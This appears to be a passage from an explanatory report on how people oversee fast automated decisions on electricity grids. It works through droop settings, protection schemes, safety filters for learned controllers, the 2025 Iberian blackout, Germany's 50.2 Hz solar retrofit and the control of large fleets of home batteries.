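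These times exclude the effects of automatic response and of load damping, the tendency of some motors to draw less power as frequency falls. Both slow the fall, and on a healthy grid governors and batteries would normally stop it well before 49 Hz. But if those devices had to wait for a person's approval, an operator would have roughly the time shown in the table to give it. If she took ten seconds to read an alarm, check it and click, she would be too late in every row. She might not find the right alarm at all, since a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of them, as Cassiadoro and colleagues point out. People therefore have to make these decisions before the event.

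### Droop and inverter settings

The commonest advance decision is droop, the percentage change in frequency that would make a device change its output by its full rated power. For a typical governor it is 5%. A battery can follow the same rule:

extra power = rated power × (fall in frequency ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

For example, a 100 MW battery with a 4% droop would deliver its full 100 MW if the frequency fell 2 Hz below 50 Hz. At 49.8 Hz, the fall is a tenth of that, so the battery supplies 10 MW more than before. This ignores the deadband, a narrow range around 50 Hz in which the battery doesn't respond to small fluctuations. If the controller measures the fall from 49.98 Hz, the edge of a 0.02 Hz deadband, the battery supplies 9 MW more.

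Somebody chose the 4% droop setting beforehand, though nobody approves those 10 MW at the time. With a droop of 2%, the same battery would supply 20 MW. The battery also needs power in reserve. If it is already discharging at 95 MW, it can add only 5 MW, whatever its droop setting. A person or a scheduling program therefore has to hold back some capacity hours earlier, which may mean losing the income from selling it.

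A setting that works well for one battery can cause problems when many batteries use it. Suppose twenty such batteries are at one end of a long line and a generator fails at the other end. Frequency drops to 49.8 Hz, and within about a second the batteries together send another 200 MW down the line. If the line was already nearly full, the extra power relieves the shortage but overloads the line. AEMO (2025) considers this a priority risk for Australia, where it expects more than 30 gigawatts of batteries to connect by 2050. Its draft review found that existing and planned batteries are spread widely enough to mitigate the risk in the short term. Frequency measurements at a single battery can't reveal this risk, so engineers have to study the whole network before deciding where faster response is desirable.

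Small inverters have similar settings for voltage. In North America, many of these come from IEEE 1547, a technical standard for connecting small generators and batteries to local networks. The standard requires an inverter to offer several ways of controlling reactive power, and the network company chooses among them. One is a curve that links reactive power to voltage. On the 2018 edition's default curve for areas with a lot of solar, the inverter begins to absorb reactive power when voltage is 2% above normal, and it absorbs 44% of its rating at 8% above. At 5% above, halfway along, a 5 kilovolt-ampere inverter would absorb about 1.1 kilovars, which pulls the local voltage down a little. (A var is the unit of reactive power, as the watt is of ordinary power.)

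However, the inverter uses this curve only if the network company asks for it. Otherwise the standard's default is a constant power factor of one, so the inverter neither absorbs nor supplies reactive power, however high the voltage goes. Other settings determine how long the inverter must stay connected when voltage or frequency is abnormal, and when it must disconnect. So a standards committee, a regulator, a network company and an installer together decide what a rooftop inverter does in the first second of a disturbance, and they may have made their choices years apart.

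### Schemes that operators arm

Droop and voltage curves apply all the time. For rarer and more drastic actions, such as disconnecting a power station, engineers build protection schemes that control-room staff can arm and disarm. In North America, these are called remedial action schemes.

Suppose hydro plants in a valley send 1,400 MW to a city over two lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 1,400 MW. An automatic scheme that the operator armed earlier in the day detects the failure and disconnects 400 MW of generation within a fraction of a second. She doesn't approve the disconnection when it happens, but she decided when she armed the scheme that it should happen if a line failed. In the evening, when the valley sends only 900 MW, one line can carry everything, so she disarms the scheme. If she left it armed, a false signal could disconnect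 400 MW unnecessarily.

This gives her more oversight than a droop setting does, because she can take account of the day's weather, maintenance and flows. VDE's "curative" approach to line failures would need schemes like this. But she might also make new mistakes, such as forgetting to arm the scheme, or arming it while one of the hydro plants is out for repair and there is less generation for it to disconnect. And the scheme helps only with the failure its designers planned for. If a fire brings down both lines, disconnecting 400 MW won't save the city's supply.

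Operators also keep automatic schemes for threats to the whole grid. NESO's system defence plan includes schemes for low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse.

### Filters for learned controllers

A droop setting is a simple rule, and an engineer can work out on paper what the device will do at any frequency. This is much harder for a controller that has learned its behaviour from data or simulation. It may perform well on average and still propose something dangerous in a state it has rarely met. A safety filter sits between such a controller and the equipment. It lets permitted actions through and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one:

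minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over u, subject to u ∈ U and f(x, u) ∈ K

Here u_L is the action the learned controller proposes, and u is the action the filter sends on. U is the set of actions the equipment can carry out, and x is the current state of the grid. The function f is the filter's model of the grid, which predicts the state that would follow from each action. K is the set of states people have declared acceptable, for example those in which every voltage and line flow is within limits. Many filters look several steps ahead, so an action that is harmless now doesn't leave the controller without a safe option later.

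For example, a fleet of batteries might be on a street where voltage is already 2% above normal and must not go more than 5% above. In the filter's model, each megawatt the batteries discharge raises voltage by another 0.5%. The learned controller proposes 10 MW, which would bring voltage to 7% above normal, so the filter reduces the discharge to 6 MW, the most it can allow. An operating envelope, which limits how much power a household device may import or export, restricts actions in a similar way.

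Now suppose the network company has opened a switch nearby, but the filter still uses the old map of the network. Each megawatt now raises voltage by 0.8%, so the permitted 6 MW brings it to 6.8% above normal, well over the limit. The filter records no violation because it has solved its equation correctly using the old map. An engineer could guard against this by requiring the limit to hold for any effect up to 0.8% per megawatt, but then the filter would never allow more than 3.75 MW, even on the many days when 6 MW is safe. People have to choose between the two caps by deciding how much output to give up for safety.

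There may also be no permitted action. If voltage is already 6% above nominal when the filter starts, the batteries could lower it by charging, but not if they are full. The designers therefore have to provide a fallback, such as disconnecting the solar panels or, if there is time, handing the problem to an engineer.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey methods for keeping AI agents within limits in power systems and other engineering fields. They describe the need to define the conditions a system was designed for, detect when it has left them and switch to safe behaviour. For example, a monitor could compare the measured voltage with the predicted one, and the system could stop relying on the model once the two disagree. But they list weak integration of such monitoring and a lack of safety guarantees when conditions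 change among the field's recurring gaps. They also note that gaps in a system's specification can create hazards even if no component fails.

### Half an hour by hand

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when several kinds of advance decisions are wrong at once. Both mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 p.m., and more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The panel's presentation of its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

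People were busy in the half hour before the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, describes two periods of power swings. At 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth about once every 1.6 seconds, and this lasted five minutes. The panel traced it to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, distant parts of the European grid pulled against each other in a slower swing that repeated about every five seconds.

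Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol for such oscillations. According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, they switched more lines into service, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but these measures also left many lines more lightly loaded. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage.

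Spain's main tool against high voltage on the transmission grid was the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Staff connected and disconnected the reactors by hand, and had disconnected some during the oscillations because voltage at times dipped too low. At 12:32 the oscillations had subsided, voltage was within limits, and about 58% of reactor capacity was in use.

### Ninety seconds without them

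Then voltage began to rise at many points on the grid. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by about another 200 MW. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected automatically. The panel's timeline of the events that followed is measured in seconds.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
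| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected | |

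The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised voltage further and pushed more plants over their limits. The cascade took about 30 seconds, from the transformer's disconnection near Granada to the complete blackout at 12:33:27. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) gives the same estimate. The direct-current link kept sending a fixed amount of power to France almost until the end, because the setting operators had chosen to counter the oscillations was still in force.

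An operator who noticed the voltage rise the moment it began would have had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and another 19 before the second. In that time she would have had to recognise a problem that no European control room had met in this form, choose which reactors to connect, and carry out the switching. The panel found that connecting the remaining reactors would have taken longer than that. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a section of the final report which notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's scale for grid incidents, which counts one only after 30 seconds.

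The frequency formula explains little of this. Frequency fell at the end, as a result of the lost generation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* emphasises the panel's finding that even much higher inertia wouldn't have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. More heavy rotors give more time to respond to a shortage of power, but they don't stop generators from disconnecting when voltage is too high.

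### The rules that failed

The most damaging advance decision was the Spanish rule that renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the ordinary power they produced, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it produces, so plants that cut their output by 500 MW also stop absorbing about 100 megavars. That raises voltage just when the grid needs them to absorb more. A plant with a voltage curve like the one in IEEE 1547 would have absorbed more reactive power as voltage rose.

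Spain's voltage limits also left almost no room for error. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain sometimes allowed up to 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so an operator could legally run the grid at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect. Many plants were set to disconnect at voltages below even those limits, and some did so instantly when a short delay might have let a spike pass.

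Large conventional generators were supposed to help control voltage. The rule required their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several fell short, and they faced no financial consequence. The rule also didn't specify how quickly a plant should respond, so a plant could comply all year and still not help during the minute when voltage control was most needed. Bialek (2026) counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support that day, few of them in the south.

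The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls too low. It worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It was meant for a shortage of generation, where cutting demand restores the balance. But cutting demand also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel wants defence plans that detect fast voltage changes and act on them.

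Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued in its own report that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly, and that static equipment like this can't make up for generators that fail to provide the dynamic control the rules require. Its planners had assumed that all generators would comply. The panel agreed that generators had underperformed but also recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, which implies that the operator's arrangement was too slow. The panel took no position on liability. For oversight, the planners' assumption matters more than the dispute. If staff plan each day as though every plant will follow its settings, someone has to check that the plants do, and the panel found that many did not.

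### Is the alternative a person who clicks "approve"?

Lew and colleagues leave the fastest decisions to AI, and the only alternative they consider is a person who complacently approves them. They are right that approval would be useless for frequency response. With an inertia constant (H) of 2 seconds, an operator would have a few seconds at most to approve each battery's response.

People already govern fast decisions on the grid by setting the machines' responses in advance. The engineer who sets a droop, the operator who arms an automatic scheme and the regulator who decides how long inverters must stay connected all do this before a disturbance begins. They have time to consult studies, argue and change their minds. Most of these devices don't need AI. A droop controller does one multiplication, and its behaviour is far easier to predict than that of a learned controller doing the same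 job.

The Iberian blackout supports the worry about delay, but not the one about complacency. The staff who switched reactors by hand were making real decisions, and nothing in the panel's published findings suggests that they approved a machine's proposals without thinking. They ran out of time, even though the event took over a minute to unfold, much longer than the one-second threshold Lew and colleagues use. Whether a person can decide depends on how long she takes to notice, choose and act with the equipment she has. If that takes five minutes, she can't respond in time to a problem that develops in one minute, any more than to one that develops in a millisecond.

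Automation also contributed to the problem. Generators disconnected automatically within fractions of a second, and this drove the cascade. Some useful automatic equipment was slow by design. Bialek notes that transformers that adjust voltage automatically have built-in dead zones and delays to prevent unnecessary operation. An automatic reactor controller would need a similar compromise. If it had connected a reactor whenever voltage exceeded 420 kilovolts for half a second, it might have switched repeatedly during the oscillations at 12:03. If it had waited for a minute, it would have been no better than the staff. Engineers with weeks to work on the problem can find a reasonable delay by simulating many disturbances.

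Advance rules can cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. Yet much of what went wrong in Spain was foreseeable, and people had the information to suspect that the rules were inadequate but hadn't changed them in time. Bialek stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. The panel found root causes so similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe that it began by amending two recommendations from that investigation.

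Spare capacity is probably the best protection against events that nobody has foreseen. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. An operator with such a reserve doesn't have to guess which transformer will fail first, or why a group of small solar plants will suddenly disconnect, something the panel still couldn't fully explain. Reserves cost money every day and are rarely needed, so people also have to decide in advance how much to hold.

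People can also deal with surprises by reviewing them afterward. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel met 16 times over ten months to explain a cascade that lasted half a minute. It had to get data from many companies, and it now wants a permanent system for sharing such data so that legal negotiations don't delay the next investigation. It also wants operators to investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, when one plant with a wrong setting does little harm and an engineer can correct it before many plants fail together. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Until operators, plant owners and regulators change the settings, the machines will respond to another voltage rise much as they did on 28 April.

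## How can people oversee thousands of small devices that act together?

Suppose 100,000 home batteries are charging at 5 kW each, and a price signal makes them all switch to discharging at 5 kW. Demand falls by 500 MW and supply rises by 500 MW, so within about a second the grid has a 1,000 MW surplus. Each battery accounts for only 10 kW of that, roughly what an electric shower draws.

The grid of Continental Europe runs from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) gives the normal contingency for this grid as the sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation or 2,000 MW of demand. If the 100,000 batteries switch from charging to discharging, the effect is the same as losing 1,000 MW of demand. That is half the demand limit, so 200,000 batteries would reach it. If they switch from discharging to charging, the effect is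 like losing a 1,000 MW power station, a third of the generation limit. Smaller grids have lower limits, so fewer batteries would reach them.

If each battery instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it switches, about 167 batteries switch per second on average, and the power balance shifts by about 1.7 MW each second. In the four seconds between AGC signals, that adds up to less than 7 MW, which a few power stations can easily follow. The total change after ten minutes is still 1,000 MW, so the danger comes from the timing.

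### Germany's 50.2 Hz setting

Until 2011, solar plants on Germany's local networks had to switch off as soon as grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense for a single roof, because solar panels can keep a local network's wires live after it loses its connection to the main grid, endangering people working on them. An abnormal frequency is one sign that the connection has been lost.

But frequency is the same across the whole grid, so every inverter with this setting would switch off at the same moment. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics and energy ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys which found that about 9,000 MW of solar could shut down abruptly on a sunny day, three times the European reserve of 3,000 MW. If a surplus of 2,000 MW had pushed the frequency up to 50.2 Hz, switching off 2,000 MW of solar would have corrected it,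 but switching off 9,000 MW would have caused a shortage of 7,000 MW.

Watching the panels on an ordinary day would not have revealed this. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012) notes that such faults can stay hidden as long as frequency remains within 0.2 Hz of normal. It gives a rough estimate that small generators with unsuitable high-frequency settings totalled 35,000 MW in Continental Europe by the end of 2010, mainly in Germany and Italy.

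Correcting the setting was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation from VDE's forum for network technology, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings, averaging less than 30 kW each. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems much larger than 100 kW. FNN expected the work to take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per installation. FNN left out systems of 10 kW or less, which included those on most single-family homes.

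The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), the ordinance that required the retrofit, called for inverters to reduce output gradually as frequency rises, where possible. Inverters that would have to be replaced to do this got a fixed switch-off point instead, at one of sixteen frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. Network companies had to spread these points evenly across the affected capacity in each control area. If 5,000 MW of solar were divided among all sixteen points, about 310 MW would switch off at each 0.05 Hz step. Inverters that could do neither kept their old setting.

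The last deadline for the retrofit was the end of 2014. By that August about 200,000 installations had new settings, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). A group of 90,000 medium-sized installations had missed a May deadline because network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. The ministry had also found that wind, biomass, small hydro and combined heat and power plants with a total capacity of 27,000 MW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, so the government extended the retrofit to about 21,000 of them.

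Since 2018, solar inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output in stages. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this has helped steady the grid's frequency during some disturbances.

### The Blue Cut fire

Devices from different manufacturers can also react the same way. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a fault on a 500-kilovolt line. Protection equipment correctly cleared it in about 42 milliseconds, and the fault didn't cut off any solar plant, but 1,178 MW of solar generation stopped. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) counts 26 affected solar developments, with inverters from ten manufacturers. These were all large plants, and the local utility found no noticeable loss of small solar, so the case is evidence about shared settings but not about home systems.

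NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar output to a false frequency reading. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, so some inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. About 450 MW more was lost because many inverters pause whenever voltage drops more than 10% below normal. These plants took about two minutes to return to full output.

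The false readings did so much harm partly because manufacturers took a standard that listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz to mean that their inverters *must* disconnect at that frequency. NERC recommended clarifying that they *may* disconnect if the equipment needs protection. The manufacturer and the Californian system operator agreed that the inverters would wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, long enough to ignore a distortion that lasts a fraction of a second.

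NERC looked further and found eleven losses of this kind between August 2016 and May 2017. Its *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* documents later ones. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) says that a significant amount of small, distributed solar also reduced its output during faults in California in 2021. Large customers can also reduce their demand during faults. In July 2024, 60 data centres in Virginia dropped 1,500 MW of demand during a single fault, according to PV Tech's *Australia's AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* (2026).

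### When the control room loses contact

On 29 December 2025, a cyberattack hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, says the farms could no longer communicate with the local network company, which lost remote control of them. The farms kept generating electricity.

Customers kept their power, but the staff could no longer monitor the sites through the usual channels or command them to stop. That did little damage on a snowy December day. On a sunny holiday with low demand, the company might have needed to reduce the sites' output quickly, and it would have had to send crews or disconnect whole lines. Anyone who supervises a fleet by remote command therefore has to decide in advance what the devices will do when no commands arrive.

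### Operating envelopes

With an operating envelope, the network company does not have to command each device. It sets each home's limits for a stated period, and the household's software or its aggregator chooses freely within them.

Suppose 50 homes with solar panels share a feeder, the line that serves their neighbourhood, and the feeder can safely carry 200 kW back towards the substation. If nobody else is using power, each solar home can export 4 kW. If other homes on the feeder are drawing 50 kW, they use up that much of the solar power locally, and the limit rises:

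export limit per home = (reverse-flow limit + other homes' demand) ÷ number of solar homes = (200 + 50) ÷ 50 = 5 kW

This ignores voltage limits, which could require a lower figure, especially for homes at the far end of the line.

A fixed limit has to be 4 kW all year, because at any time the other homes might be drawing nothing. A limit that changes through the day lets households export more, but it depends on a forecast or on current measurements. If the company expects the other homes to draw 50 kW and they draw only 20 kW, the reverse flow could reach 230 kW, 15% more than the feeder can carry. The company needs some margin for such errors and a fallback limit for when a connection is lost. A good fallback is 4 kW, since the feeder can carry it whatever the neighbours do.

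Staff supervise an envelope by deciding how to calculate the limits and how to share them out. Equal shares are easy to explain but may waste capacity, because a home near the substation can often export more than one at the end of the line without raising voltage too far. Renew Economy's *Should big batteries be forced to sit on empty* calls such "dynamic" exports a friendlier approach than turning solar off.

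Envelopes protect local wires, but they don't prevent devices from acting at the same time. The 100,000 batteries that switched from charging to discharging at 5 kW could all have stayed inside an envelope of 5 kW in each direction. Changing the envelopes can even cause a jump. If the company raises the limit for each home from 4 kW to 5 kW on 2,000 feeders like this one at exactly 2 p.m., 100,000 homes could together add as much as 100 MW at once. The company can avoid this by changing the limits gradually or at slightly different times.

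### Delays, staged updates and size limits

Random delays work well for jobs that aren't urgent, such as responding to a new price or reconnecting after a disturbance. Fixed delays are less useful because devices that start waiting together also finish together. At the time of the Blue Cut fire, for example, inverters that had disconnected typically waited five minutes before returning. A battery that provides frequency response can't wait ten minutes, so it needs a droop setting instead.

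A company can limit the damage from faulty software by updating a fleet in stages. If it first updates 1,000 of its 100,000 batteries, a mistake that switches those 1,000 from charging to discharging changes the power on the grid by 10 MW. The next stage might include 10,000 batteries, and the same mistake would then change it by 100 MW. An engineer can study the results for days before she approves each stage, so human-in-the-loop control is practical. She should also scatter the first 1,000 batteries across many neighbourhoods, since 10 MW on one feeder would overload it.

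However, staging would have exposed the German setting only if frequency had reached 50.2 Hz during the trial. Laboratory tests are better for rare conditions. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers fed recordings of the distorted voltage into their inverters, and one model reproduced the false reading. They could have run a similar test before selling the inverters if they had thought of that kind of fault.

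Limiting the size of a group of devices that act together works even when nobody has found the fault. ENTSO-E recommended that the plants disconnecting at 50.2 Hz never produce more than 4,500 MW in total across Continental Europe, which would allow about 6,000 MW of capacity with that setting. Its inventory suggested that about 8,200 MW would still have the setting after the German and Italian retrofits, so ENTSO-E asked other countries to act too. The limit came from simulations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in which a mass disconnection before the retrofits could make frequency collapse even after automatic devices began to cut off customers.

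This limit applies to all plants that share a setting, whoever owns them. A cap on the size of each aggregator would have missed the German problem, in which hundreds of thousands of owners had the same setting. It would also miss a manufacturer that can reach all of its inverters. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's information security office has warned that Chinese-made inverters could leave the country's supply open to interference. A regulator would need to know each device's maker, software version and protection settings, as well as its owner, to apply size limits properly.

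### Australia's emergency backstop

Rooftop solar can also become a problem gradually. SMARD, a German site for electricity market data, warns that small installations that produce regardless of price can endanger grid frequency as their number grows. Australia has reached this point sooner than most countries. Its rooftop capacity rose from about 7,000 MW in 2018 to 25,000 MW in 2025, and in South Australia it is close to 90% of peak demand, according to pv magazine's *Sun’s out, load’s gone* (2026). Vorrath and Hannam reported in September that the demand left for all other generators had fallen to 2 MW in one state (*Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, 2026).

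Low demand is a problem because a grid may need some conventional generators for inertia and voltage control, and these can't run below a certain output. Suppose a state's customers are using 2,000 MW and rooftop panels supply 1,700 MW of it. Other generators need to supply the remaining 300 MW, and they can export another 200 MW to a neighbouring state. If the conventional generators can't go below 600 MW in total, they produce at least 100 MW more than the state can use or export.

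AEMO's *Minimum system load* describes three tiers of notices that warn the market when such a surplus threatens. Grid batteries can help by charging, provided they aren't already full. AEMO has therefore encouraged, and sometimes forced, their owners to discharge them beforehand and keep them ready to charge. The owners object to losing income, and the batteries may fill up before the surplus ends. The Clean Energy Council, an industry lobby group that Renew Economy cites, gives the example of a five-hour surplus that outlasts batteries with two to four hours of storage.

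If these measures aren't enough, AEMO can call on the emergency backstop. The NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism* explains that local network companies can temporarily reduce rooftop exports or pause generation, but only when AEMO instructs them to. Removing 100 MW would take 25,000 homes exporting 4 kW each. Western Australia, South Australia, Queensland and Victoria already have such a mechanism. Endeavour Energy, a network company in New South Wales, says the requirement will start there in November 2026.

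The backstop is a better example of human control than most fast automation. Sunshine and demand are fairly predictable, so AEMO's staff have time to try other measures before deciding whether to use the backstop. It wouldn't help in the first seconds after a fleet of batteries acted at the same time, and it depends on whether the inverters respond to the command. AEMO has called for effective monitoring and enforcement to improve compliance in every region, according to Renew Economy, and wanted Queensland to extend its backstop to all small solar systems.

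A drill is the most direct way to find out how many systems will respond. *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, August 2026) describes a plan to switch off rooftop solar systems as a test. If staff send the command to homes exporting 100 MW and output falls by only 60 MW, they know that cutting the full 100 MW in a real emergency would require about two-thirds more homes. The drill can also show whether the panels come back on gradually or all at once.

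A network company could disconnect home solar systems without sending a message to their inverters, by raising the local voltage until the systems disconnect by themselves. *Emergency PV backstop mechanism* (Khashei, Rajabpour and colleagues, 2026) models how far the company would have to adjust its transformers to do this. The method could still work if the company lost its communication link to the homes, but it would expose every customer on the network to higher voltage, and the company couldn't choose individual homes. It also uses the same automatic reaction that contributed to the blackout in Spain, so the engineers would have to know the inverters' actual settings very well.

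### Conflicting commands

A home battery may receive commands from both the local network company and an aggregator. Suppose the country is short of power at 6 p.m., and the aggregator tells the battery to discharge at 5 kW. Many nearby batteries are already discharging, so the feeder is at its reverse-flow limit and the network company tells the battery to stop.

If the battery follows whichever command came last, the two programs may keep overriding each other. The aggregator's program detects that 5 kW is missing and repeats its command. This overloads the feeder again, and the network company's program repeats its own command. With 10,000 batteries affected, up to 50 MW could switch on and off repeatedly. Both programs are working correctly, so an engineer who looked at only one of them would have trouble finding the cause.

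A simple remedy is to treat the network company's command as a limit and the aggregator's as a request within it. If the aggregator requests 5 kW and the limit is 2 kW, the battery discharges at 2 kW and the aggregator has to find the other 3 kW elsewhere. Across 10,000 batteries the gap is 30 MW, which the system operator may have been counting on, so the aggregator and the operator need to know about the limit before 6 p.m. They could also lose the remaining 2 kW from any battery whose household overrides the command.

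Always giving the local limit priority also has a drawback. A cable can usually carry a modest overload for a few minutes, but a grid whose frequency is falling needs power within seconds. Engineers could write an exception that lets batteries exceed the cable's normal limit for, say, 30 seconds to support frequency, as long as voltage stays in range. The battery can't determine which danger is greater, so the companies have to agree on the exception beforehand. The aggregator's legal duties may affect who has to give way.

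Companies can also come into conflict by relying on the same battery. An aggregator might sell the battery's 5 kW as reserve while the network company expects it to have enough charge left to relieve a feeder at 7 p.m. This conflict is harder to detect if the network company doesn't know where the battery is, and Taft and colleagues warn that aggregators can mask the locations of their devices. They also warn that a switching operation can make a device less valuable, or even a problem, between the sale of its services and their delivery.

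### What manual takeover can mean

Lew and colleagues want people to be able to take manual control of a virtual power plant, but what a person can take over depends on where the decisions are made.

Under central control, one program in a control room sets the output of every device. One advantage is that the program can use information from the whole network. Nair and colleagues cite a simulation in which 28% of transformers were overloaded by 2050 under central control, compared with about 81% when devices followed their default local rules. But the central program in that simulation had perfect foresight, which no control room has. Communication is another obstacle. In an interview with the trade publication Utility Dive around 2019, a Hawaiian utility executive said that a network for commanding all the expected devices would be prohibitively expensive. The chief engineer of San Diego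 Gas and Electric, also interviewed, thought that controlling so many devices from a control centre in less than a second was almost impossible.

Layered control gives each control room fewer things to manage. In a design by Lorenzo Kristov, each home manages its own devices, and the local network company deals only with the net power flowing into or out of the home. The system operator sees each local network as a single resource. Staff at one layer don't need to know what happens inside the layer below, as long as the power flow between the two layers is right.

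The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has proposed autonomous energy grids, in which software does more of the work. The basic unit is a cell, such as a home with an energy management system. Cells form larger cells at the level of a feeder and then a substation. Each cell optimises itself within limits on voltage, current or price, and passes as little information as possible to the next. NREL's Benjamin Kroposki told Utility Dive that the aim was to control hundreds of millions of devices second by second. He gave the example of the area around San Francisco, where 4 million customers with five devices each would have 20 million devices.

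| Approach | What sets a home battery's output | What staff can do by hand | If the home loses its connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | A program in the control room | Stop the whole fleet or chosen groups, or give them a fixed output | The battery needs a preset fallback |
| Layered control | The home's own system, within a limit at the connection | Change that limit, or ask the layer below for a different total flow | The home can keep to a safe default limit |
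| Autonomous energy grid | Software in the cell, which coordinates with other cells | Change the cells' limits or goals, isolate a cell, or switch cells to a simple preset mode | The cell continues to optimise itself |

Central control lets an engineer take over most quickly, but it also creates the greatest opportunity for error. If she stops a fleet of 100,000 batteries that are each discharging at 5 kW, the grid loses 500 MW at once, as if a power station had failed. If the fleet stopped gradually over ten minutes, the grid would lose less than 1 MW per second. A stop button for a large fleet should therefore have a gradual setting for ordinary use and an immediate one for cases where the fleet is doing more damage than its sudden loss would.

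With layered control, she might ask a local network company to reduce its exports by 50 MW. Its staff or software would choose which homes cut back, using the company's knowledge of which feeders are full. This takes longer and works only if each layer has someone on duty who can act. She also can't reach an individual battery to find out why it isn't working properly.

In an autonomous energy grid, there may be no central program to take over. Bryan Hannegan, head of the Colorado utility Holy Cross Energy, expected the control room to become "more like air traffic control", with staff guiding the cells and intervening in the most important operations. If an engineer tightened a voltage limit, each cell would adjust and its neighbours would adjust in response, so she might not know the result until the whole group had settled. A preset mode would make takeover more predictable, such as one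 in which every battery gradually goes to zero and every inverter follows its standard voltage curve.

There was little practical evidence about any of this when Utility Dive reported on it. Kristov put autonomous energy grids 10 to 15 years in the future. Hannegan's utility had begun a field test with four houses but had published no results. It was running the houses both as a group and separately, with and without a connection to the control room. A test that small can show how a home behaves when the staff lose contact with it, but not what happens when an engineer changes one limit and 100,000 homes respond.

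## How much control do households keep?

Control room staff see a fleet of home batteries as a number of megawatts. The batteries' owners know things the staff don't, such as whether guests are coming or someone at home is ill. An owner who can act on that knowledge oversees her own equipment, even if she never monitors it while it runs.

Suppose an aggregator wants 10,000 home batteries, each with 5 kW of power and 10 kWh of storage, to supply 50 MW for two hours. The owners can limit this in several ways.

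| Form of control | What the household does | What it costs the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at enrolment | Accepts the terms or stays out | If only 4,000 owners join, the fleet supplies 20 MW |
| A stated preference | Keeps 20% of the charge for power cuts | The batteries run for 1.6 hours at full power instead of two |
| Notice before an event | Prepares for the event or opts out of it | A fleet that promises two hours' notice can't replace a power station that fails without warning |
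| Override during an event | Takes back control of its own device | The supply can shrink while the grid is relying on it |
| Leaving the scheme | Withdraws for good | The aggregator loses 5 kW in every later event |

A battery reserve reduces the energy available to the grid but adds almost no uncertainty, since the aggregator knows about it when making its offer. Overrides are harder to plan for. Suppose 10,000 thermostats can each cut demand by 1 kW, and each household has an independent 10% chance of overriding. About 1,000 households will override, rarely more than 60 above or below that number, so the operator can rely on a cut of roughly 9 MW.

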